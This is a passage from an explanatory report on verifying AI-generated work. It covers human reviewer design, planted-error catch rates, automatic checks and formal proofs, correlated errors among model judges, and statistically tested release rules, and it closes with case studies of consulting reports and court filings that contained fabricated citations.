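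Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own work. This is a good reason to choose reviewers who know the subject and care about the result, but expertise doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. CORA's users were dermatologists answering questions about dermatology, and the physicians who missed most of the errors in patient messages were also doing familiar work.

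How well people catch errors depends partly on what they are shown. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations from an AI sometimes made people rely on it more, even when it was wrong. Explanations reduced that reliance when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone, a condition that accounts for most of the conflicting results. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows which area influenced the software, but a doctor still has to make the diagnosis. By contrast, a clerk who sees a picture of the invoice next to the amount can check in seconds whether the two agree.

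Putting the source passage beside each claim will help reviewers most with copied facts and figures. They can check a £140 travel limit, for example, directly against the passage. With interpretations, such as a diagnosis, a passage can seem to support a wrong answer and may make it more convincing.

### Designing a review step

The reviewer should know the subject well enough to have done the task. Ideally it is someone other than the person who prompted the model, because that person has already read the draft and found it plausible. The reviewer also needs enough time for the check and the authority to stop the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that can only record an objection from one connected to the system so that it blocks rejected items. Several companies that promise "a human in the loop" may have only the weaker arrangement. *AI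 Debt* proposes writing the check into the definition of a finished task, so that an unchecked draft never reaches a colleague.

How well people catch errors depends as much on the screen as on the reviewer. Jarmak notes that a reviewer may seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed to judge. A good screen puts the source next to each claim, with enough context to show the date, the unit and any conditions, and makes correcting an error as easy as approving the output. General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" achieve little, and a specific instruction such as "Compare the currency with the top of the scan" is more useful. The people Kelley and colleagues surveyed already knew that AI makes mistakes and disliked being reminded, but they responded well to direct instructions to check, and some asked how to do it.

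Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. It doesn't eliminate it, since the dermatologists answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. For invoices, a clerk can type the total from the scan and ordinary software can compare it with the model's figure, so nobody has to notice a discrepancy. This takes nearly as much work as manual entry, so it suits bank account numbers better than stationery bills. For long documents, writing a full answer first would mean doing the whole job. A reviewer can instead use the source to list what the document ought to contain before reading the draft, and then look for each item. This turns a search for something missing into yes-or-no questions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI judges became much better at spotting omissions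 when they worked this way, but the method has yet to be tested on people.

| Task | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does before seeing the model's answer | Errors to plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoice | The scan beside the entry | Types the total and the account number | Total before tax, swapped digits |
| Answer from a policy | The whole paragraph, with its date and version | Nothing | Last year's limit, a dropped condition |
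| Contract summary | The contract beside the summary, with clause numbers | Lists the clauses a summary must cover | A missing liability clause, a cap that favours the wrong party |

The last column is for measuring how many errors the reviewers catch. Rechecking a random sample of approved work does this badly, because errors are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, and missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors is more efficient. Someone takes outputs already known to be right, puts one error in each and mixes them into the normal queue. Reviewers know that the practice exists but not which items are planted, and software removes those items before anything goes out.

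If reviewers catch c of the n planted errors, their catch rate d is c/n. If they also find f real errors in the same period, the number of real errors they missed is roughly

$$\text{missed} \approx \frac{f\,(1-d)}{d}$$

Suppose a company plants 50 errors in a month's 2,000 invoices. The clerk catches 35 of them, so the catch rate d is 70%, and she also finds 56 real errors. The estimated number of real errors she missed is 56 × 0.3/0.7, or 24. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, which puts the missed errors between roughly 13 and 44, still a far better estimate than most companies have for their own review.

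The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Any reviewer will look good if the planted errors are obvious typos, so the best source is a list of errors the model has made, including omissions. Litvak does not settle how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and did not count false alarms. A company should count them, since a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate. It can also help to give reviewers an occasional case with no draft, which keeps them in practice and shows how often they make mistakes unaided.

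A low catch rate isn't necessarily the reviewer's fault. The results by type of error are usually a guide to what to change first. If the clerk catches wrong totals but misses wrong currencies, the screen may be cropping the scan too tightly. If she misses more at the end of the day, she has too many invoices. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and setting aside working time free of oversight. Ranking reviewers by the results is a poor idea, because people who expect punishment for a missed error will start rejecting work they have no reason to doubt.

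## Automatic checks, and deciding what can go out unreviewed

Software can check every item a model produces, even when the queue is long. But each kind of check looks for one kind of error and misses the others, however often it runs. Format rules, totals, software tests and computer-checked proofs follow fixed logic, so a pass has a definite meaning. A second model used as a judge can look for almost any error but can't rule any out.

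| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | Every field has a permitted value | A plausible wrong value |
| Totals that must reconcile | The figures agree with each other or with a second record | Anything outside the sum, such as the supplier |
| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs |
| Computer-checked proof | The program has a stated property for every input that the statement covers | Anything the statement leaves out |
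| Second model as judge | Nothing for certain | Mistakes that both models make |

### Rules and totals

A format or range rule for invoices might require a real date, a currency the company uses, a supplier on its list and an amount between £1 and £20,000. Such rules cost almost nothing to run, and one of the most useful rejects empty fields. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches supplier invoices to a company's expense records. Its first attempts to read nine PDF invoices missed the invoice numbers from a healthcare supplier, the issue dates from a telecoms supplier and the dollar totals from a cloud supplier. The resulting tables had all the right columns, so the later steps would have run without an error and reported a plausible match rate. A critic model detected the gaps, but a fixed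 rule against empty fields could have caught all three.

A format rule can't detect that an amount should be £47,900 instead of £48,200, but a reconciliation rule sometimes can, because some figures determine others. Suppose an invoice lists items at £120, £80 and £50, with a total of £250. If the model reads £80 as £30, the lines add up to £200 and the software flags the invoice. A misread amount passes only if another mistake cancels it exactly. But the lines still add up to the total if the model records the wrong supplier, enters euros instead of pounds, or takes the £250 as the amount due when the invoice adds tax below it.

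Comparing the invoice with a separate record, such as a payment, catches more errors. The system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built accepted a match if the supplier names were similar enough, the amounts agreed to within a cent and the dates were no more than seven days apart. Eight of the nine invoices matched. The ninth, for $425, had no match because its payment fell in the next period, so the mismatch was worth checking but was not an error. These conditions can also match an invoice to the wrong payment, for example when one supplier sends two invoices for the same amount in the same week.

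### Tests and proofs

A company can test a query, formula or script written by a model by running it on inputs with known correct results. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass shows only that the code worked on the inputs tested. The 530 over-edited code repairs described earlier had all passed their tests, although about a third had changed something else about the program. More testing helps. For example, fuzz testing automatically feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes, though even millions of inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

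A formal proof can cover all of them. It needs a mathematical description of how the program behaves, an exact statement of what the program must do (the specification) and a chain of logical steps from the description to the statement. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is why proofs suit language models so well, because a hallucinated step does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

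The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026, from Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a general statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB.

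Claude wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, and Rocq's core checked all 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A person therefore has to read only the statements and the description of the machine. The work took a few weeks and uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

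The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on a modelled version of Linux and of one type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover bugs that the 239 entry points don't reach. It also covers only crashes, so a program that always exits normally with the wrong answer would satisfy it. For some targets Claude could not produce a proof, and Anthropic published the statements Claude had failed to prove.

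### Why most business output has no specification

Those proofs were possible because somebody could write down exactly what "no crash" means. OpenNET describes related work in which Claude proved that the Linux version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard, which sets out the data format in detail. Few business tasks have a standard like that. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine, whose behaviour engineers can define precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, which has guidelines but no formula. A summary of a supplier contract is much closer to the seat. People can name some properties it must have, such as mentioning the liability cap, but no formula defines when a summary is fair or when a complaint deserves a refund.

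A company can still use proofs for the parts of a process that follow fixed rules. Take the rule that refunds over £500 need a manager's approval. For every possible request *r*, the payment code should satisfy

$$\text{amount}(r) > 500 \;\text{ and no approval for } r \;\Rightarrow\; r \text{ is not paid}$$

A proof of this statement would cover requests that no tester had thought of, but it would not check whether a language model had read the customer's email correctly. If the model reads £5,000 as £500, the code handles the request as a £500 refund that needs no approval, and the statement remains true.

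Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells that kind of expertise, but the refund example supports their point independently. Keles adds that the description of the machine and the proof system also need checking, and that a mistake in any of these can invalidate a proof that covers every input.

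### A second model as judge

For work that has no specification, many companies use another model to judge the output. It can catch a missing condition or a wrong year in a summary, which an arithmetic check would not. But it may miss these errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first model. Catalini and colleagues had to make an assumption about this overlap when they modelled how far checking will fall behind. Several studies have since measured the overlap, or something close to it.

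Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges went together, on a scale where 0 means that one judge's errors reveal nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

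$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. If φ̄ stayed at 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Agreement can still help to sort the output, because the panel was right on only about 63% of the remaining pairs.

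Kohli's figures may overstate the problem. The dataset includes many pairs on which people themselves disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings that most people didn't choose. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. But a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, which is close to how a company would use them, also gave about two effective votes.

Questions with clearer answers show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*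 (2026) compared 105 pairs of small models and found a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors on the same questions. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 models would cut them to about a quarter, but on one set of questions averaging did not reduce the models' shared bias.

Buying the judge from a different supplier helps less than one might expect, because models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Google model and a Writer model that have no publicly stated connection. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. That pair is an extreme case. Kohli summarises the study as covering more than 350 models and finding that, on some tests, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree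 a third of the time. The study also found more shared errors among accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

These tests mostly gave every model the same question and nothing else. A judge that can open the source document, rerun a query or recalculate a total has evidence beyond its training, so its mistakes should overlap less with the writer's. The AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment caught every planted defect once they had enough lookups to check every line. Narrow tools can still miss a lot. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial detector caught 72% of the faulty references collected from real manuscripts. Such a detector complements a program that tests links, but it doesn't replace a person who opens the source.

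### A team of critics and a 92% success rate

The system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built for financial analysis shows that model judges are useful and that their value is hard to measure. It has more than 50 agents, one of which plans the work and states what an acceptable result looks like. Once the user approves the plan, other agents write and run code. Critic agents, which use models from different suppliers than the agents that write the code, can reject the result and send it back. If they still reject it after several retries, the task returns to the user for a new plan.

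The researchers, who work for the company that makes the system, examined 522 sessions with real users:

| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No critic asked for a repair | 130 |
| Accepted after a critic of code or charts sent it back | 344 |
| Accepted after the final critic sent it back | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

The first three rows add up to 481 sessions, or 92.1%. The paper rounds this to 93% and calls it the practical ceiling for automatic checking of such work. But "success" means only that the user didn't reject the result. Users miss errors, as the experiments with human reviewers showed, so some of the 481 results were probably wrong. Users may also have rejected sound work because they disliked its style.

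Most of the repairs came from the critic that reads code. It caught problems such as syntax errors and misused software commands, many of which would have produced an error message anyway. The final critic checks whether a finished result answers the user's question, which is harder. It caught 7 of the 48 faulty results that reached it (15%).

One task had a known answer, a $40 difference between the nine invoices and the expense records. A single leading model found the $40 in 6 of 10 runs and sounded equally confident in all ten. Asking it to check itself made its results worse, as in several of the studies described earlier. The team of agents was right in 18 of 20 runs but took about four minutes, compared with one or two for the single model. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. On this evidence, critics probably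 help, but the 92% figure is an acceptance rate, and a company can learn very little from it about how many accepted results were correct.

### Testing a release rule

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if the company knows how often the answers the judge passes are wrong. The company can then release high-scoring answers and send the rest to people, which is called selective release. Ahuja's test used stated confidence as the score, and 3 or 4 of every 20 configurations let more errors through than intended. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a way to choose a release rule with a statistical guarantee.

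In their set-up, a generator model answers a question, and a verifier model scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it. If the score is too low, the generator revises its answer and the verifier scores it again, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to reach the minimum within the limit goes out, and if none does, the task goes to an expert. Three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and ten possible limits give 30 candidate rules.

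The company chooses among them before it releases anything:

1. It draws pilot tasks at random from its normal work and assigns each one a minimum score at random.
2. It runs the models on each task until an answer reaches that score or the ten rounds end.
3. An expert marks every answer that reached the score as right or wrong.
4. For each rule, software counts the answers that the rule would have released and the errors among them, and tests whether the true error rate is below the company's tolerance.
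5. Of the rules that pass, the company adopts the one that releases the largest share of tasks. If none passes, experts continue to do everything.

One mark can count for several rules. If an answer reaches 0.95 in round three, every rule with a minimum of 0.95 and a limit of three or more rounds would have released it. A rule with a minimum of 1.00 might have released a different answer, so the mark doesn't count for that rule.

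Here is the test in step 4. Suppose a rule would have released 100 of the marked answers, one of them wrong, and the tolerance is 5%. An error rate of 1% looks safe, but the rule might have been lucky. If its true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no error or one error in 100 answers would be

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} = 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037$$

This figure is the p-value. A company that accepts a 5% risk of approving an unsafe rule can approve this one, since 0.037 is less than 0.05.

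If the company tries ten rules, one error in 100 answers is no longer strong enough evidence to accept a rule. If all ten have a true error rate of 5% and each is tested on its own 100 answers, each has a 3.7% chance of passing by luck. The company's chance of adopting a rule that passed by luck is then 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or about 31%. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk of 5% by the number of rules, so each rule needs a p-value below 0.005. One error in 100 gives a p-value of 0.037, and even no errors gives 0.0059, which narrowly fails. A rule with one error would need 146 marked answers to pass.

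Cho and Sun accept a 10% risk and use a less strict correction, Holm's method, which relaxes the requirement after each approval. They also make it easier for ten-round rules to pass, because these release the most tasks. With 30 rules, the first ten-round rule needs a p-value of about 0.011 or less, and a shorter one needs about 0.0025 or less. A company can avoid most of this correction by choosing one or two rules before the pilot starts.

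### What the method released

Cho and Sun tested it on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, such as how much one segment's sales grew in the year when another figure peaked. The generator was a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the verifier was the stronger GPT-6 Luna. Revision raised the share of right answers from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. But releasing every tenth-round answer would still have let through more than twice the errors allowed by the 5% tolerance.

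For comparison, they also tested rules that trust the verifier without any expert marks and release an answer after several high scores in a row. These are the results on 1,000 questions that played no part in choosing the rule:

| How the company decides what to release | Questions released | Wrong among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.72% |
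| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 1,000 expert marks | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 3,000 expert marks | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method, 5,000 expert marks | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The figures of 2.50% and 24.17% are averages over 30 repetitions of the pilot. With 1,000 marks, the method approved a rule in 3 of the 30 and left everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000 marks, it approved the same rule in 29. That rule requires a perfect score, allows ten rounds and releases 25% of the questions. A company that runs one pilot would therefore release either about a quarter of its questions or none, and more marks would improve its chance of being allowed to release that quarter.

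The error rate stays at 1.20% because it always comes from applying the same rule to the same questions. Answers to a quarter of the 1,000 questions were released, and three of those 250 answers were wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still within the tolerance.

So many marks were needed because most of them were for the two rules with lower minimum scores, which release far more answers. By the paper's formula, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 marks would have been for answers with a perfect score, and two errors among those would have been enough to block approval. The number of marks needed also grows quickly as a rule's true error rate approaches the tolerance. In a simulation, a rule whose error rate was five percentage points below the tolerance needed 600 marks, while one a single point below needed 16,300. A better model can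 therefore reduce the experts' work before launch even if it doesn't allow more tasks to go out unreviewed.

A company whose clerks already check every invoice can collect the marks without extra work by recording each verdict next to the judge's score. The guarantee then depends on the clerks, because the method counts only the errors they notice. If they miss three errors in ten, a rule that seems to stay at 5% may really release 7% wrong. Cho and Sun avoided this problem by using the benchmark's answer key and a corrected automatic grader instead of live experts. They also left out 377 questions whose right answers they could not settle, and real work would include such cases.

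### Why a higher score or another attempt may not help

Raising the minimum score never increases the number of tasks released, and raising the limit on rounds never reduces it. Cho and Sun prove that neither change has a predictable effect on the error rate among released answers.

Extra rounds add new answers to those already released. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks pass in the first round, with one error, so 2% are wrong. In the second round another 30 pass, with four errors, and the rate rises to 5 in 80, or 6.3%. In the third round another 10 pass with no errors, and it falls to 5 in 90, or 5.6%. The rate rises if the new answers are worse than the old ones and falls if they are better, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

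Both outcomes occurred in the researchers' data on 1,676 especially hard questions. With a minimum of 0.90, allowing a second round nearly doubled the share of questions released, from 32% to 63%, but errors rose from 13.5% to 14.4%. With a minimum of 1.00, going from one round to ten cut errors from 6.25% to 1.48%. Repeated attempts give a generator more chances to correct its mistakes, but also to produce a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

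Raising the minimum score can introduce errors because it changes which answer goes out, as well as how many. A correct answer that scores 0.92 would go out under a minimum of 0.90. Under a minimum of 0.95, the generator has to revise it and may replace it with a wrong answer that scores 0.97. Stricter minimums did reduce errors in these experiments, so this is a reason to test a rule, not to choose a lenient one. If the generator and the verifier both misread the same column, the wrong answer can get a perfect score every time.

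### Setting the tolerance

The 5% tolerance in the study is only an example. A company can work out its own from the invoice formula, in which a check pays when its cost *v* is less than *dp*(*L* − *r*). With the error rate among released answers in place of *p*, releasing without a check makes sense as long as that rate is below

$$\frac{v}{d\,(L - r)}$$

For the $100 invoices, with a $2 check that catches 70% of errors and a $6 repair, the break-even error rate is 3%, so a rule that gets 1.2% of its released answers wrong would be well worth adopting. For the bank account numbers, with a loss of $1,000 and a check that costs $5.50, the break-even rate is 0.8%, so the same rule would be a mistake. Showing that an error rate is below 0.8% takes about 380 marked answers with no errors, even for one rule chosen in advance.

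If the company sets a tight error tolerance, it may be unable to release anything unreviewed. On the hard questions, the rule with a perfect score and ten rounds had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but in all 30 repetitions, 800 marks were too few to approve any rule at a 5% tolerance. At a 10% tolerance, 800 marks were enough in 22 of the 30. The company may therefore have a safe rule but too little evidence to approve it. It can then collect more marks or leave the work with its experts.

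### When the guarantee lapses

Cho and Sun guarantee that, with a probability of at least 90%, the chosen rule's error rate is within the tolerance. They assume that the tasks keep coming from the same mix as the pilot, and that the generator, the verifier and the way they work together do not change.

The mix of questions matters because the tolerance applies to the average over all released answers. Suppose a rule gets 1% of routine questions and 10% of hard ones wrong. If nine in ten released answers are to routine questions, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If a new client sends in many more hard cases, so that they make up half the released answers, the rate rises to 5.5%, above a 5% tolerance, even though the models haven't changed. For the same reason, a rule can meet a 5% limit overall while getting every invoice from one small supplier wrong. A company that can't accept that should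 test each important type of case separately, which requires more marked answers.

Changing the model undermines the pilot's results more directly, because the experts marked answers that the old generator wrote and the old verifier passed. A new verifier may give perfect scores more often, so that the same rule releases twice as many answers, and their quality is unknown. Since providers withdraw models about once a year, a company should expect to repeat the pilot that often and to send every answer to experts in the meantime, unless it has the new model's answers marked before the old model is withdrawn.

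Smaller changes may go unnoticed, so an expert still needs to grade a random sample of the released answers each month. This sample can reveal changes in both the model and the questions, while rerunning old test cases can reveal only changes in the model.

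## What organisations have done: published failures and the checks they adopted

Organisations rarely publish their systems' error rates, so most of what outsiders know about their checking comes from work that was released with errors. The best-documented cases are reports by large accounting and consulting firms, because readers can look up the sources they cite.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

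In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The final report, dated July 2025, cost about US$290,000. It attributed a nonexistent book to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford and two sentences to a federal court order that does not contain them.

Emails that the department (DEWR) released under freedom-of-information law show that three days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting issues, nine of them broken links in the footnotes. This came close to a proper check, but the invented book had no link, so testing links could not have exposed it. Someone would have had to search for its title, and apparently nobody did.

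Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, he told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the book, whose title was outside Crawford's field, and knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review published the story in late August.

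Deloitte at first played the problem down, proposing on 22 August to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and assuring the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the invented court quotation, which the report had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

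The report had cited six page ranges in the invented book. Deloitte's list of corrections replaced all six with the same chapter of a real book, without page numbers. Deloitte maintained that the findings had not changed. If so, the authors probably never based those findings on the references. The findings may still be sound, since the review also drew on interviews and an analysis of the system's code, but readers can't judge that from the footnotes.

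In September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. According to letters in a second release by the employment department (DEWR), the department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code, and Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, roughly a fifth of the price, and Deloitte agreed to repay it.

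Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed a review of the whole document, and the firm reissued it on 26 September. The new version has a note about the approved tool for analysing code, but Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention the AI that had formatted the citations. The public notice, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), describes the update as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, although Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of the court case.

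### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Weeks later, a similar problem came to light in Canada. Deloitte had written a 526-page staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's health service for almost C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, published in November 2025, identified at least four references in it to papers that do not exist or that nobody could find.

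The outlet contacted the researchers the plan named as authors. One of them, Martha MacLeod, replied that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. In a province short of nurses, the plan had cited this nonexistent analysis as evidence that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones.

In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it selectively, to support a small number of research citations. The firm promised corrections and stood behind its recommendations. The health department also defended the plan, saying that its lasting value was a model for forecasting staff numbers and that the false references did not affect this model. That may be true of the forecasts, but the plan's claim about incentives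 still lacks the evidence cited for it.

A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no power to investigate. Ricochet reports that this was because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company not registered with the regulator, rather than with the registered firm, Deloitte LLP. The professional standards that many people associate with the Deloitte name therefore did not cover this work.

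### What GPTZero found at EY and KPMG

In 2026 GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, began scanning consulting firms' public reports for false references. It profits from finding them, and its investigations end by recommending its product, but its findings are easy to check because it publishes the references it objects to.

The first target of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* was a 44-page study of fraud in loyalty schemes that EY Canada had published in late 2025. GPTZero found references to Forbes, Wired and Gartner pages that did not exist, and counted 16 of the 27 sources as faulty. The 16 include misattributed sources and broken links, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, though they are sometimes all reported as invented. Information Age puts the share above 70%, but 16 out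 of 27 is about 59%.

Readers could have caught the clearest error without an outside source, by comparing two pages of the study. The summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and put the unused share at 30% to 50%. Six pages later, the study gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would require a total of at least $400 billion.

For the second figure, EY's study cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero traced the reference to a financial technology blog, which had published it word for word six months earlier. An article in the Canberra Times later cited EY's study, and more than 60 newspapers carried the article. The usual citation checks would not have exposed the figure, because the newspaper's reference led to a real report by a well-known firm. A reader would also have had to check EY's own reference.

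EY Canada withdrew the study in May 2026. It said it was reviewing how the article came to be published and that the study was not connected with any client's work. In its published statements, it did not explain how staff had used AI.

KPMG's case concerned claims about other companies. In October 2025 its international organisation published a report on customer service and AI agents, with case studies from many countries. GPTZero examined all 45 of its references in June 2026. Only five were accurate, and another 12 were too vague to trace. The remaining 28 appeared to refer to real sources but had wrong titles, and often wrong authors or dates too. GPTZero also compared the 33 sources it could identify with the report's claims. Putting its two tables together gives this result:

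| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure, usually because of a wrong title (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated, usually several wrong details (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but a correctly written reference did not indicate that the claim was true. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported the text, compared with 6 of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations. For example, the KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that a claim about a Japanese railway's AI agents rested on a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In a Microsoft article cited for a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were people. Using a program to correct the titles would have made the KPMG report look better without making it more accurate.

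KPMG could also have checked its claims with the organisations it described. In comments to the Financial Times, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's national railway and Britain's health service all disputed what it said about their AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG withdrew the report and opened an investigation. Its spokesperson said the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include human oversight and checking independent sources.

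GPTZero suspects that a research tool wrote the case studies and that nobody checked them, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The withdrawal shows that the content was unreliable, however it was produced.

### Why a faulty reference doesn't prove that AI wrote it

In July 2026, GPTZero reported false or unverifiable references in four reports by PwC's Middle East firm, and the Financial Times verified the findings, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. One web address ended in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). ChatGPT adds such a tag to links it supplies, so this is good evidence that someone used it to find the page, but it doesn't show whether anyone then read the page. Researchers at PwC had already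 measured how often models' citations fail to support their claims, in the study by Onweller and colleagues.

Accenture's case, in November 2026, is less clear. GPTZero flagged 31 references in three papers: 15 of 89 in an agriculture report, and 7 of 102 and 9 of 54 in two research papers by Accenture staff. Accenture said its review of the agriculture report found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but it declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) cautions, despite its headline, that not all 31 are invented studies. GPTZero also flags real publications cited with wrong titles, dates or authors, which are mistakes people make too.

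The cause of an error matters less to a report's readers than whether the claim is true. The agriculture report credited AI with raising the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but according to GPTZero, the cited study was about Africa. That makes the claim unsupported, even if an analyst wrote it. The cause matters more to the firm, because fixing an analyst's slip is different from fixing a research tool that makes the same kind of error in every report.

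Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about AI, KPMG already had guidelines on checking sources, and EY spoke of an organisation-wide commitment to responsible use. None of them has described a step that holds back a report until a named person has opened every source. Without such a step, a policy depends on people remembering it when a deadline is near.

### Invented cases in court

Courts provide a larger sample than consulting firms, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which generative AI produced false content, usually invented citations. The database listed 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. A year later it listed 1,455. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases,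 including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI.

More people use AI than in 2025, but judges also know what to look for and Charlotin probably hears about more decisions than he used to, so the rise doesn't measure how much worse the problem has become. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody counts the filings that used AI without trouble, so the total can't be turned into an error rate.

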